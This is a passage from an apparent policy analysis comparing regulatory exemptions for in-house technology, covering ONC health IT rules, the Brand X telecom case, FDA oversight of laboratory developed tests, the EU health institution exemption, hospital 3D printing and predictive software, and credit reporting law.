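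A separately incorporated management company is a harder case. In its discussion of law firms, ONC's proposal treated a firm that supplied certified software "directly or through an entity it owns or controls" as offering health IT. That wording weakens the argument that a hospital can avoid developer status by supplying software through a subsidiary. But it attributes a subsidiary's conduct to its owner, not an owner's conduct to its subsidiary. A developer's subsidiary might therefore still try to use the exclusion, even though it would be representing practices in negotiations with its own parent. The regulation does not address this conflict of interest, though ONC could respond that such a company is not really acting for the practice.

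At the May 2023 meeting, Hans Buitendijk of Oracle Health, a member of the advisory task force, asked about suppliers that provide both the software and the outsourced staff who run it for a hospital or practice. Nelson said it would depend on the facts of each case. Later in the meeting, another member, Deven McGraw of the genetic testing company Invitae, generally supported the exclusions but warned that listing them would set ONC up for "whack-a-mole", because people would keep bringing arrangements not on the list.

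Little public evidence exists on whether any organization has set up a management company to escape the rule. ONC's account of the comments describes the risk but names no firm that had done so. The law firm Holland & Knight's *ONC Proposes Updates To Information Blocking Regulations* (2023) interprets the proposal as excluding "traditional forms of management services agreements". If that is right, many existing companies qualified without changing anything, and the number of turnkey contracts reveals little about avoidance. Contracts that moved from just under half to just over half after the definition took effect in February 2024 would be better evidence, but companies do not have to publish their hours or costs. ONC left the definition unchanged in its October 2026 rule, but this is only weak evidence that it has seen no abuse, because that rule was meant to reduce regulation.

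### Brand X: internet access and the line that carries it

American telecommunications law has faced a similar question for much longer. Under the Communications Act, companies that offer "telecommunications service", which roughly means carrying data for the public for a fee, are common carriers and must serve others on reasonable terms. A cable company that sells internet access uses telecommunications, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided in 2002 that it offers only a single "information service". Under that classification, it did not have to open its lines to competing internet providers.

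One of those competitors challenged the decision and lost in the Supreme Court in *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). The court held, six to three, that the FCC's reading of an ambiguous law was reasonable. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Says Broadband Cable Lines Need Not Be Shared with Competing ISPs* (2005), the majority saw internet access and the line as functionally integrated, like the components of a car, rather than functionally separate, like pizza and pizza delivery.

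Justice Antonin Scalia compared cable internet service to pizza delivery in his dissent, which is summarized in LexPlug's *National Cable & Telecomms. Ass'n v. Brand X Internet Servs*. He argued that a pizzeria that brings a pizza to a customer's house is offering delivery, and that a cable company that provides the path to the internet is likewise offering telecommunications. Free Press, an advocacy group, agreed with him and objected that the FCC was using two legal labels for the same stream of data.

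The ruling left cable companies free of common-carrier duties for their internet service, and nobody else took them on. With a turnkey package, the medical practice is at least still accountable, though under the more lenient standard.

A management company would probably be offering its records software under either the majority's or the dissent's approach in Brand X. Some practices buy payroll services from one firm and records software from another, and doctors use the software directly all day. The software is therefore more like the pizza delivery in the dissent's example than the car engine in the majority's. ONC's exclusion is best understood as a deliberate exception to the ordinary meaning of "offer," made to help small practices.

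The two tests can also give opposite results. Suppose a company reads scans with its own software and sends clinics only a written report. The clinics never use the software apart from the report, so under the majority's integration test the company arguably offers only a report. But if nearly all of the company's hours and costs go into the software, it would count as offering software under a more-than-half test. An integration test tends to favor companies that sell finished services, including AI developers, while a more-than-half test favors companies that combine software with a lot of other work.

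In Brand X, the majority deferred to the FCC under a doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The FCC later changed its position several times, and in 2024 it again classified internet access as a telecommunications service. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. In January 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit read the Communications Act for itself, ruled that internet providers offer only an information service, and set aside the FCC's 2024 order. The result was the same as in Brand X, but it was based on the court's own reading of the law, so the FCC cannot reverse it just by adopting a new interpretation.

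ONC's definition could face a similar challenge. The Cures Act also refers to entities "offering" certified health IT and does not define the word. A court would probably decide for itself what "offering" means, and might find that a company offers health IT when 49% of its package is software. Management companies have no reason to bring such a case, since they benefit from the exclusion, but a developer whose consulting business competes with theirs might.

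## Laboratory tests: selling a kit or running the test in-house

A company that invents a blood test can sell laboratories a kit containing the chemicals and instructions. It can also open its own laboratory, have doctors send in samples, and sell the results. Patients may get the same result either way. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most kits of moderate or high risk before they go on sale, but has mostly left tests made and used within one laboratory to the rules for certifying laboratories. The FDA decided to end this difference in 2024, but a federal court stopped it in 2025.

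### What each set of rules checks

Congress created the modern system of medical device regulation in 1976. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) explained that the agency had since generally not enforced device requirements for laboratory developed tests, which a single certified laboratory designs, makes and uses. In the 1970s laboratories mostly made such tests in small numbers for local patients, and a doctor in the same hospital often interpreted the result.

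The FDA has long maintained that these tests are legally devices, so the exemption was a choice not to enforce the law. It still worked much like an own-use exclusion, because a laboratory could sell results to thousands of outsiders as long as it alone used the test.

Laboratories that make their own tests need certification under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers. FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, the economic analysis for the 2024 rule, describes what CLIA does not check.

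| | Kit sold to laboratories (FDA) | Test kept in one laboratory (CLIA) |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Whether the test is safe and effective | How the laboratory operates and whether its staff are qualified |
| Official review before patients use the test | Yes, for most tests of moderate or high risk | No |
| Check that the result identifies the disease | Yes, as part of that review | No |
| Rules on how the maker designs and changes the test | Yes | No |
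| Duty to report harm to patients | Yes | No |

The third row concerns clinical validity. A test could measure a protein perfectly and still be useless for diagnosis if people with and without the disease have similar amounts of it.

Reports of harm matter because a single laboratory may never see a pattern. The FDA discovered from several manufacturers' reports that high doses of biotin, a vitamin supplement, were distorting certain blood tests. Its investigation led to the redesign of several of these tests. It could not tell which laboratories' in-house tests had the same fault, because those tests were not in its database.

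### Selling results as a business

The FDA estimated that an application for review costs between $250,000 and $4.5 million, depending on the type. Spread over five years, that is $250 to $4,500 per test if 200 people a year need it, and $1 to $18 if 50,000 do. A company with a rare test therefore has the most to gain from keeping it in-house, and it loses little by doing so, since one laboratory can easily handle all the samples. Large laboratory companies also keep common tests in-house, taking samples from across the country.

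Genomic Health, a California company, launched Oncotype DX in 2004. The test scores the activity of 21 genes in a breast tumor to estimate the chance that the cancer will return. Hospitals sent tumor tissue to the company, which ran the test in its own laboratory and sold the results. Theranos built its own blood-testing machines, but ran them in its own certified laboratory instead of selling them. It had FDA clearance for only one test. CMS inspectors found serious problems at the laboratory, and in 2016 the company voided two years of results from its machines. The certification system caught the failure only after patients had received the results.

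These histories do not prove that either company chose its structure to avoid the FDA, since running the only laboratory also lets a company keep its methods secret and earn a fee on every test. Agendia, a Dutch company that ran a rival breast cancer test, MammaPrint, in its own laboratory, sought FDA clearance voluntarily. According to CLP's *The FDA and IVDMIAs*, it had hired a quality manager in 2003 because it expected the agency to step in eventually.

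The FDA has also described businesses that claim a connection to a laboratory to use the exemption. Some contract manufacturers call themselves consultants while they design and validate tests for their customers' laboratories to perform. Some developers offer software for high-risk medical uses through partnerships with laboratories. The agency worried that the exemption would discourage kit makers from inventing new tests, since a laboratory could copy an approved kit without seeking approval itself.

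### OvaSure, a test designed at Yale

In June 2008 LabCorp, a large American laboratory company, began offering OvaSure, a blood test for ovarian cancer in high-risk women. FDA's *OvaSure™ Manufacturer Letter* (2008), sent that August, noted that LabCorp advertised a sensitivity of 95.3% (the share of cancers the test finds) and a specificity of 99.4% (the share of women without the cancer who test negative).

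Suppose 10,000 women take such a test and 20 of them have ovarian cancer. If the test performs as advertised, it finds 19 of the cancers and wrongly flags about 60 other women. If its true specificity were 97%, it would wrongly flag about 300. A small error in validating the test could therefore lead to needless follow-up, possibly including surgery, for hundreds more women.

In September FDA told LabCorp that OvaSure did not qualify for the exemption. According to the agency's *Laboratory Corporation of America Warning Letter* (2008), researchers at Yale University designed, developed and validated the test, and an outside manufacturer made the materials to Yale's specifications. LabCorp ran OvaSure in one laboratory, but *FDA Takes Action on Ovarian Cancer Screening Test* explained that a single entity also had to develop and manufacture the test. LabCorp therefore needed approval, which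 it did not have.

LabCorp (2008) replied that it had only licensed intellectual property from Yale, had bought no products from the university, and had validated the test itself. It also argued that laboratory tests are not devices, and warned that many useful tests begin in academic research centers. It still withdrew OvaSure in October, about four months after the launch.

The FDA's position prevented an easy workaround in which a company designs a test and licenses the instructions to 100 laboratories, each of which assembles its own copy, so that nobody sells a kit. But LabCorp's objection has some merit. If it did repeat the validation, it may have understood the test about as well as the inventors did, and the risk to patients does not depend on where the inventors worked. The FDA's letter also left unclear how much of the design work a laboratory would have to do itself to qualify.

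### Scores that doctors cannot check

The FDA had already tried to narrow the exemption for tests that use an algorithm. FDA (2006) announced draft guidance on tests that combine laboratory data with an algorithm, usually run as software, to produce a diagnostic result. Critics complained that the definition was unclear, and the agency rewrote it, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Second Draft Version of IVDMIA Guidance* (2007).

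The second version, FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Multivariate Index Assays* (2007), covered a test that met two conditions:

1. It combines several variables into a single result for one patient, such as a risk score.
2. The user cannot see how the test reached the result, and cannot derive or verify it independently.

A company's private formula for predicting disease from a patient's age, sex and genes would meet both conditions. The Framingham score for heart disease risk would not, because its formula is public and doctors know how to interpret it. A test that met both conditions would need the same review as a kit, even if only the laboratory that made it used it.

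The FDA's draft counted the doctor who orders the test as a user. That doctor depends on the laboratory to explain the score even when the company runs the test in-house. A company might have escaped the definition by publishing its formula, but only if doctors could then interpret the score themselves.

The draft, which the FDA never finalized, would have given laboratories 12 months to comply, plus another six if they applied for review in that time.

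### The FDA's 2024 rule

In May 2024 the FDA decided to phase out the exemption for nearly all in-house tests over four years. Laboratories would have had to start reporting harm to patients after one year, and to seek review of new high-risk tests after three and a half years. The agency argued that its reasons for leniency in 1976 no longer held, because many in-house tests are now marketed nationwide, rely on complex software, and guide decisions about diseases such as cancer.

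Laboratories did not have to register their tests, so the FDA had to estimate how many existed. In New York State, which reviews in-house tests itself, about 50 of the 500 laboratories certified for the most complex work made their own tests, averaging 67 each. The FDA applied the same rates to the 11,808 such laboratories nationwide and estimated that 1,181 of them made about 79,000 tests. Its low estimate was half these figures, and its high estimate was double.

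The FDA estimated that the rule would cost $1.29 billion a year (range $0.57 billion to $3.56 billion) and produce benefits worth $3.51 billion a year (range $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion). The benefits are uncertain partly because nobody knows how many patients rely on in-house tests. At one academic hospital system, such tests made up 3.9% of the tests doctors ordered but 45% of the different tests available. The FDA assumed that 10% of patients who had a diagnostic test had an in-house one.

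### Are in-house tests less accurate?

Some of the FDA's evidence came from the COVID-19 pandemic, when laboratories had to request emergency authorization. Of the first 125 requests from laboratories for molecular tests, 82 were for tests with design or validation problems. But these laboratories were working in a hurry, and the figure includes no comparison with kit makers.

New York's reviews are more representative of ordinary work. The state approved 46% of applications as first submitted and another 33% after a second round, while 20% still fell short. One laboratory's test for cytomegalovirus, which can be dangerous to transplant patients, detected only two of the virus's four subtypes. Reviewers caught the mistake and helped the laboratory redesign the test. The reviews found real faults, but they do not show whether kits have fewer.

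The FDA also cited one of the few direct comparisons between in-house tests and an equivalent FDA-authorized test. Nineteen laboratories tested reference samples for genetic variants. Only seven reported every variant correctly, and the in-house tests were less accurate overall than the authorized one. Some commenters argued that a reanalysis of the data supported a different conclusion, but the reanalysis only raised the number of laboratories that reported every variant correctly to eight.

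Seven out of 19 may be less bad than it sounds, because a laboratory failed by this measure if it made a single mistake. A laboratory that identified each variant correctly 95% of the time would get 20 variants in a row right only 36% of the time. The authorized test still did better on the same task, but the study covered only 19 laboratories and one type of test, so it cannot show how in-house tests perform in general.

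A larger comparison, published by Kim and colleagues in JAMA Oncology in 2018, found little difference between in-house tests and FDA-approved ones. It covered almost 7,000 results from samples sent to laboratories to check their accuracy in testing three cancer genes. Both kinds of test were more than 97% accurate overall. Laboratories may take extra care when they know they are being checked, but that applies to both kinds of test.

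The exemption has therefore probably given some patients less accurate results, especially where a laboratory validated its test badly. The evidence does not show that in-house tests are generally worse, and it does not provide a reliable count of the patients harmed.

### The laboratories' case, and the FDA's exceptions

Laboratories argued that they could often catch mistakes without the FDA. One hospital laboratory director told the agency that doctors call with three to ten questions a week, when a result does not fit the patient's symptoms. The laboratory can then look at the patient's records, ask for another sample, and change the test if necessary. A kit maker in another state would find this much harder.

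Commenters also warned that patients with rare diseases would lose tests. The FDA's existing special route for rare conditions limits a test to 8,000 uses a year nationwide, and they said only six diagnostic products had used it in more than 30 years. Without the exemption, a hospital might stop offering a test it runs 200 times a year.

These are good arguments for exempting a hospital laboratory. They are less persuasive for a company that receives samples by mail from doctors it has never met, though the old exemption covered both. Some hospital laboratory directors complained that distant commercial laboratories did not hear about their own errors.

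The FDA accepted part of the laboratories' case. It planned to keep exempting certain transplant tests, tests made within the military and veterans' health systems, and simple manual tests like those of the 1970s. Tests that New York had approved would not need FDA review before use. A hospital system's laboratory could also skip that review, and most of the rules on manufacturing quality, for a test that filled a need no authorized test could meet.

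This last exception applied only to patients of the same hospital system. The FDA excluded patients at an affiliated hospital with different corporate ownership, reasoning that a laboratory and doctors in one corporate entity share responsibility for the patient. A university laboratory could therefore have run a rare test without review for its own hospital's patients, but not for a partner hospital's. Buying the partner could have removed the need for review, even if the same doctors kept ordering the same test.

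Under the broadest exception, tests already on the market would not need review unless the laboratory changed them significantly, for example by adding machine learning to the algorithm. The FDA expected about half of them to change enough over the next 20 years to need review. The exception kept existing tests available but also gave laboratories a reason to put off improving them.

### The 2025 court decision

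The American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), a trade group, and other plaintiffs challenged the rule in federal court in Texas. On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan struck it down in full. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) notes that the judge cited Loper Bright. Like the Sixth Circuit in the case about internet providers, he interpreted the law for himself instead of deferring to the agency.

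The device law covers instruments, machines, chemicals for use in tests, and any "other similar or related article". The judge concluded that a device must be a tangible thing, according to ASCP's *Federal Judge Vacates FDA’s LDT Rule* (2025), a statement by a professional society that had supported the plaintiffs. On this reading, a laboratory's equipment can be a device, but running a test and reporting the result is a service. ACLA's *Federal Court Vacates FDA Rule on Laboratory Developed Testing Services* describes that work as professional testing.

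The judge also relied on the existence of CLIA. He reasoned that Congress had considered the special problems of laboratories, written a separate law for them, and put CMS in charge of it (quoted in FDA Law Blog, *Federal District Court Vacates FDA’s Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, 2025).

The FDA had argued that the definition of a device does not depend on who makes it, and that in-house tests often use the same materials and technology as kits. The agency's argument describes the risk better, since the chemistry is the same whether or not the test is sold as a kit. The judge's reading fits the word "article" better and explains why Congress would regulate laboratories separately. But CLIA does not cover clinical validity, so when the FDA's rules do not apply, no other federal agency requires a laboratory to show that its test identifies the disease.

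The decision gave the exemption a stronger legal basis. Before it, the FDA claimed it could end its leniency at any time, and it could object to a particular test, as it did with OvaSure. Now a laboratory can argue, as LabCorp did in 2008, that its service was never a device. It is less clear whether that argument would protect a laboratory that runs a test someone else designed.

The government did not appeal the court's order, according to Levenson (2025). In September 2025 the FDA removed the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" from its regulations. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimated that ending the rule would save $1.44 billion a year and forgo $3.72 billion a year in benefits, a net loss of about $2.3 billion a year by the agency's central estimates. The FDA cautioned that the ranges overlapped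 and left out any effect on innovation, and it presented the change as simply carrying out the order.

Congress could still put kits and in-house tests under one system. The VALID Act, reintroduced in 2023, would have done so, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

New York's review still applies to laboratories anywhere in the country that test samples from the state's residents. The FDA noted in 2024 that some laboratories may offer one version of a test for samples from New York and another for samples from elsewhere.

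## Devices and software that hospitals make for their own patients

Besides laboratory tests, hospitals make devices and software for their own patients. A hospital's engineers may print a plate to repair a patient's skull, and its data scientists may write a program that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. A company would often need an outside review before selling either one. EU law exempts hospitals from that review if they meet a list of conditions. US device law has no such list for hospitals, and its nearest equivalents are in registration rules written mainly for factories and doctors' offices.

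### What the EU exemption removes

Under Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, a device that a health institution makes and uses only for itself does not need a CE mark, the label a manufacturer uses to declare that its product meets EU rules. For most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients, an independent body must assess the product before the manufacturer can use the mark. A hospital that makes such software for itself must still meet the regulation's general requirements on safety and performance, but no outside body has to confirm this beforehand.

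A parallel article covers in-house tests on samples such as blood. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, explains both articles in its *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023). The guidance isn't binding. Member states can restrict particular types of in-house device.

A health institution is an organization whose primary purpose is treating patients or promoting public health. That includes hospitals and the laboratories that support them, but not a software company whose customers are hospitals. The hypothetical diagnostic firm could use the exemption only if it became mainly a provider of care.

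### No transfer to another legal entity

A hospital cannot transfer an in-house device to another legal entity. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) accepts remote use of software as long as the hospital does not make it available to a different entity. A program that doctors use on site qualifies as an in-house device, but an app that patients use at home to enter their own data does not, even if only the hospital's doctors act on the data.

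Other hospitals can benefit from the device without receiving it. They can send patient samples to the hospital that made a test and get back the results. MDCG does not discuss scans, but the same reasoning suggests that a clinic could send its scans to a hospital that analyzes them with its own software and returns a report. Hospitals can also share a written protocol for making a device, because MDCG does not regard a protocol as a device. One hospital could explain how it trained a model so that others could train their own, but sending them the trained model would look much more like a transfer.

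Whether a hospital group qualifies depends on its corporate form. MDCG treats several hospitals as one legal entity when they belong to one health institution and share an organizational number and quality management system, even if they are in different places. One hospital building can also house several legal entities. National authorities may clarify what "legal entity" means in their own country, so a structure that qualifies in one member state might not qualify in another.

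Suppose one hospital in a group of ten writes a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All ten can use it under the exemption if they are branches of one company, but only the hospital that wrote it can if each is a separate company. Sharing it with a sister hospital could then end the exemption for the hospital that wrote it, because MDCG considers that a device used outside the legal entity at any point in its life cannot be in-house.

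The group could get a CE mark, merge its companies, or have each hospital build its own version. Ten separate versions would be harder to test because each would have fewer cases. If a program detects 80% of sepsis cases, a hospital with 100 cases a year can measure that rate to within about 8 percentage points either way. Ten such hospitals using the same program would have 1,000 cases and could measure it to within about 2.5 points. In this example, a condition meant to keep in-house devices small and local makes it harder for the hospitals to tell how well their software works.

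A merger would solve the problem without changing the program, the doctors or the patients, but it would expose each hospital to the others' debts. There seem to be no documented cases of a group merging for this purpose.

### Need, scale and records

The hospital must also justify in its documentation that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance. MDCG's examples include a hospital that treats children when the marketed devices are only for adults, whose levels of some hormones differ greatly from children's. The FDA planned a similar condition for hospital laboratories in its 2024 rule.

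The hospital has to check the market before it first makes the device and keep checking afterwards. If an equivalent product appears later, the original justification remains valid, but the hospital should start moving to the marketed product. MDCG sets no deadline for the switch.

This condition would probably be the hardest for the diagnostic firm to meet if it merged with its clinics. A rival's equivalent software would count against it. But if the firm had been the only seller, it could create a gap in the market by withdrawing its product from sale.

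MDCG also excludes devices that a hospital makes purely for financial reasons, "without clinically relevant reasons". This is a weak anti-avoidance rule because it applies only when the motive is purely financial, and a hospital that wants to save on license fees can usually find some clinical advantage in its own version.

The exemption does not cover manufacture on an "industrial scale", a term neither regulation defines. MDCG suggests considering production volume, the manufacturing process and commercial aspects, and advises hospitals to make only as many devices as they expect to need. This advice makes sense for implants but is hard to apply to software, because one copy on a server can assess every patient in a large hospital. For tests, MDCG accepts that analyzing many samples does not by itself amount to industrial scale. If authorities took the same view of software, the limit would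 rarely stop a hospital from using its own program on all its patients.

The remaining conditions concern records and oversight. The hospital needs a quality management system and must publish a declaration that identifies its in-house devices and confirms that they meet the safety requirements or explains any they do not meet. It must also document the design, manufacture and performance of each device. For tests, EU law requires this documentation only for the highest risk class, but member states can extend the requirement to other classes. The hospital must give its national authority information on request, review its experience with the devices and correct any faults.

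Whether the hospital must report incidents to an authority depends on national law, so a fault that affects several hospitals' devices could go unnoticed. The biotin problem might have gone unnoticed too if kit makers had not had to file reports. But authorities can at least learn from the published declarations which devices exist, whereas the FDA could only estimate how many in-house tests American laboratories used.

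### The Commission's proposal to loosen the conditions

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to both regulations in its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025). Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation had found that the current system caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices.

The proposal would let a hospital transfer an in-house device or test to another health institution when public health, patient safety or patient health justifies it, or to deal with a public health emergency. According to a comparison of the current and proposed conditions for tests by LabMed, a British association for laboratory medicine, both institutions would have to keep the transferred test traceable, and the recipient would have to report any incident to the institution that supplied it. The law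 firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the proposal would also reduce hospitals' duties to provide information to authorities.

Summaries of the proposal differ on whether hospitals would still need to show that the market offers no equivalent. Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* reports that the Commission would drop this condition for in vitro tests, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the change without limiting it to tests. The narrower account is more likely to be right. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine's *MDR Amendments* (2026) contains wording for devices that would let a hospital keep making its own version for up to ten years after learning of a suitable product on the market. That time limit would serve no purpose if the condition no longer applied to devices.

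The ten separately incorporated hospitals could then probably share their sepsis program without merging, if they could justify the transfer on patient safety grounds. However, the hospital that wrote the program would supply nine other organizations without taking on a manufacturer's full duties. By contrast, the American rule on records software treats a hospital that hosts certified software for even one independent practice as a developer. The incident reports in the EU proposal would help the supplying hospital find faults, but they would not replace an independent assessment.

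BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical societies, wants to change the in-house rules to cut hospitals' paperwork, but opposes simplification that would endanger safety. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position on the wider reform would lead to fewer independent checks. Its members sell such checks, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

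The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, and the existing conditions apply until they do.

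### American registration rules

In the United States, Part 807 of the FDA's regulations requires most device makers to register. eCFR's *§ 807.65 Exemptions for device establishments* exempts licensed practitioners, such as physicians and dentists, who make or alter devices "solely for use in their practice". The exemption does not mention hospitals, so a hospital that employs 50 dentists may have to register to make the same surgical guide that a dentist can make for her own patients without registering.

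The regulation also exempts hospital staff whose main responsibility is to provide a service using "a previously manufactured device". This describes a technician who operates a purchased scanner, but it is a much poorer fit for a data scientist who writes the hospital's software.

eCFR's *§ 807.3 Definitions* defines "commercial distribution" as distributing a device that is held or offered for sale, but excludes internal transfers between establishments of the same parent, subsidiary or affiliate company. The exclusion matters because the duty to notify the FDA before marketing a device, which applies to most moderate-risk devices, covers only those who must register and who plan to distribute the device commercially.

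| Duty | Practitioner who makes devices for own practice | Company that moves devices only within its group |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the FDA | Removed | Remains |
| List the device with the FDA | Removed | Removed, if the exclusion applies |
| Notify the FDA before marketing | Removed | Removed, if the exclusion applies |
| Get approval for the highest-risk devices | Remains | Remains |
| Follow quality rules on design and manufacture | Remains in principle | Remains |
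| Report harm as a manufacturer | Largely removed by a separate rule | Remains |

Separate incorporation can end the EU exemption, but it makes no difference to an internal transfer under Part 807's exclusion for corporate groups. If the diagnostic firm bought its 100 clinics and kept them as separate companies, it might therefore argue that it no longer distributes its software commercially.

The same regulation weakens that argument by defining an "establishment" as a place where someone makes, assembles or processes a device. A clinic that only uses the software is not such a place, so the exclusion seems intended for goods moving between factories. The firm could respond that it isn't offering the software for sale, but in 1975 a federal appeals court held, in a case about a device called the Diapulse, that a device doctors use to treat patients can count as "held for sale" under another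 part of the device law. Relying on either argument would be a considerable risk for the firm.

The drug rules have a narrower exclusion. Their definition of commercial distribution in the eCFR leaves out internal transfers only between registered establishments under common ownership and control, so a transfer within a company's group is excluded only if the FDA already knows about the sites at both ends.

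Some hospital software is outside all of these rules because it is not legally a device. Since 2016 the law has excluded certain software that advises health professionals, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and that it does not analyze medical images. A program that explains a simple risk score might qualify. The exclusion applies equally to software that a company sells, so a hospital gains nothing under it by building its own.

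### Printing devices inside a hospital

3D printing lets a hospital make a device on site from a patient's scans. The number of American hospitals with a central 3D printing facility rose from three in 2010 to more than 100 by 2019, according to Pew's *What is medical 3D printing and how is it regulated* (2020).

The FDA's December 2021 discussion paper, *3D Printing Medical Devices at the Point of Care*, discussed who should have the manufacturer's duties and described three arrangements.

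| | Hospital uses a manufacturer's printing system | Manufacturer prints at or near the hospital | Hospital takes on the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the device | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Hospital |
| Who prints it | Hospital | Manufacturer or its contractor | Hospital |
| Who has the manufacturer's duties | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, including any contractor | Hospital |
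| One of the FDA's examples | Plastic skull plates made with an FDA-cleared system | Spinal implants printed in a room leased from the hospital | Titanium skull plates matched to the patient |

ASME's *3D Printing Medical Devices at Point of Care* (2020) summarizes a 2020 webinar where the working definition of a manufacturer's turnkey printing system included the software, the hardware, and the settings and materials needed to make a particular product. The FDA would review the system together with the device it produces. The manufacturer would then be responsible for devices it never handled, such as skull plates, and the hospital would count as a user as long as it followed the instructions.

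When a managed medical practice gets its records software in a turnkey package, accountability can move from the software's supplier to the practice. Under the FDA's approach to 3D printing in hospitals, the manufacturer that supplies the system would remain responsible. That seems to fit better with what each party knows, since the manufacturer chose the materials and tested the process, while the hospital's staff might know only how to operate the printer.

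The hospital would still have to report certain injuries and deaths, as it must whether or not it made the device, and it might become responsible as a manufacturer if it departed from the instructions. Speakers at the webinar expected hospitals to face more liability for using the system correctly. They also expected the manufacturer to collect and report complaints, although one warned that this could be hard to enforce.

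A supplier could avoid these duties by selling a general-purpose printer, which the FDA generally doesn't regulate as a medical device unless the seller intends it for medical use. A hospital that bought such a printer and designed its own implants would take on the manufacturer's duties. Matching an implant to a patient would not be enough to make it a "custom device", a narrow category that eCFR's *§ 807.85 Exemption from premarket notification* exempts from the duty to notify the FDA. The FDA considered relaxing the rules for very low-risk items that hospitals print themselves, and gave a grooming aid as an example.

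The paper was not a policy, but the FDA expected to follow it with draft and final guidance. Pew (2022) urged the agency to issue clear guidance. In May 2026 the FDA's web page for the paper still showed no later document, and the agency's list of planned device guidance, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, did not include the subject. Hospitals that print devices therefore still have to work out their duties from the general rules.

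### How hospitals test predictive software

Hospital-built predictive software is fairly common in the United States. About 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their records system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023, according to a data brief that ONC published in September 2025. About half of the hospitals using it in 2024 had software they had developed, and about 80% had software from their records vendor. Many had both. The survey counted hospitals rather than programs or patients, so it does not show how much care depends on hospital-built software.

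About four in five of the hospitals using predictive AI reported evaluating it for accuracy, and about three in four for bias. These self-reported evaluations could range from comparing a few dozen predictions with outcomes to running a year-long trial. The figures also combine purchased and hospital-built software.

Using the 2023 survey, Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on local data, and 44% for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to have done these evaluations, which gives some support to the idea that a maker understands its software better than a buyer does. But hospitals with high operating margins were also more likely to test, so the difference may partly reflect which hospitals can afford data scientists to build and check models.

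Some hospital-built programs have performed well in published studies. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, developed a program that warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate, and introduced it in stages at 19 of its California hospitals. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that patients who reached the alert threshold were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days where the program was in use, after adjusting for other differences. Aaron Boussina and colleagues found in 2024 that the death rate among sepsis patients in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego fell by 1.9 percentage points after the university introduced its own prediction model. Neither study randomly assigned patients, and hospitals with disappointing software are less likely to publish their results.

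Kaiser's program also shows how many patients "own use" can reach. A rule that applies only to organizations that supply software to others would not cover Kaiser, but it would cover a small company that sold similar software to three hospitals and reached far fewer patients.

Buying software does not guarantee that someone has tested it well. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model from the records company Epic on their own hospital's data. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and it performed much worse than Epic had reported. Although Epic had supplied the model to hundreds of hospitals, the FDA had not reviewed it before doctors used it.

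## Credit reporting and money transmission: supplying software without running the service

The health rules above mostly place duties on whoever supplies a technology, so an organization may be able to avoid them by keeping the technology in-house. Two American financial laws instead place duties on whoever operates a service, so a company that supplies only the software can usually avoid them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates companies that compile reports on people's finances, and the Bank Secrecy Act regulates companies that move other people's money.

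If the hypothetical diagnostic firm kept its software on its own servers and sent clinics only reports, a law modeled on the financial statutes would cover it. The firm could avoid coverage by giving the clinics the software to run themselves. It would also have no duty if it bought the clinics and read only its own patients' scans, because both statutes concern services for other people.

### Who counts as a consumer reporting agency

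The FCRA's accuracy duty falls on "consumer reporting agencies", such as the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A company is an agency if it meets four conditions:

1. It works for fees or dues, or on a cooperative nonprofit basis.
2. It regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, even if only in part.
3. It does so "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties".
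4. It uses some means of interstate commerce to prepare or furnish the reports.

A consumer report is, roughly, a communication from an agency about someone's creditworthiness, character or way of life that helps others decide whether to give that person credit, insurance or a job. The agency must show people their files, investigate errors they point out, and follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. People can sue an agency that fails to meet these duties.

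A lender that evaluates its own applicants is not a consumer reporting agency, because an agency must provide reports to third parties. Affiliates in a corporate group can also share what they learn from their own dealings with a customer without becoming agencies. They can share other information, such as details from a loan application, if they first tell the customer and give them a chance to object. A bank may therefore be able to keep its scoring software in a subsidiary and share the scores within the group, but the subsidiary would probably become an agency if it sold scores to other banks.

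### A foreclosure that never happened

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, which gives them money for new loans. It also licenses lenders a program called Desktop Underwriter. A lender enters the borrower's details, imports the borrower's credit reports, and receives findings on whether Fannie Mae would buy the loan.

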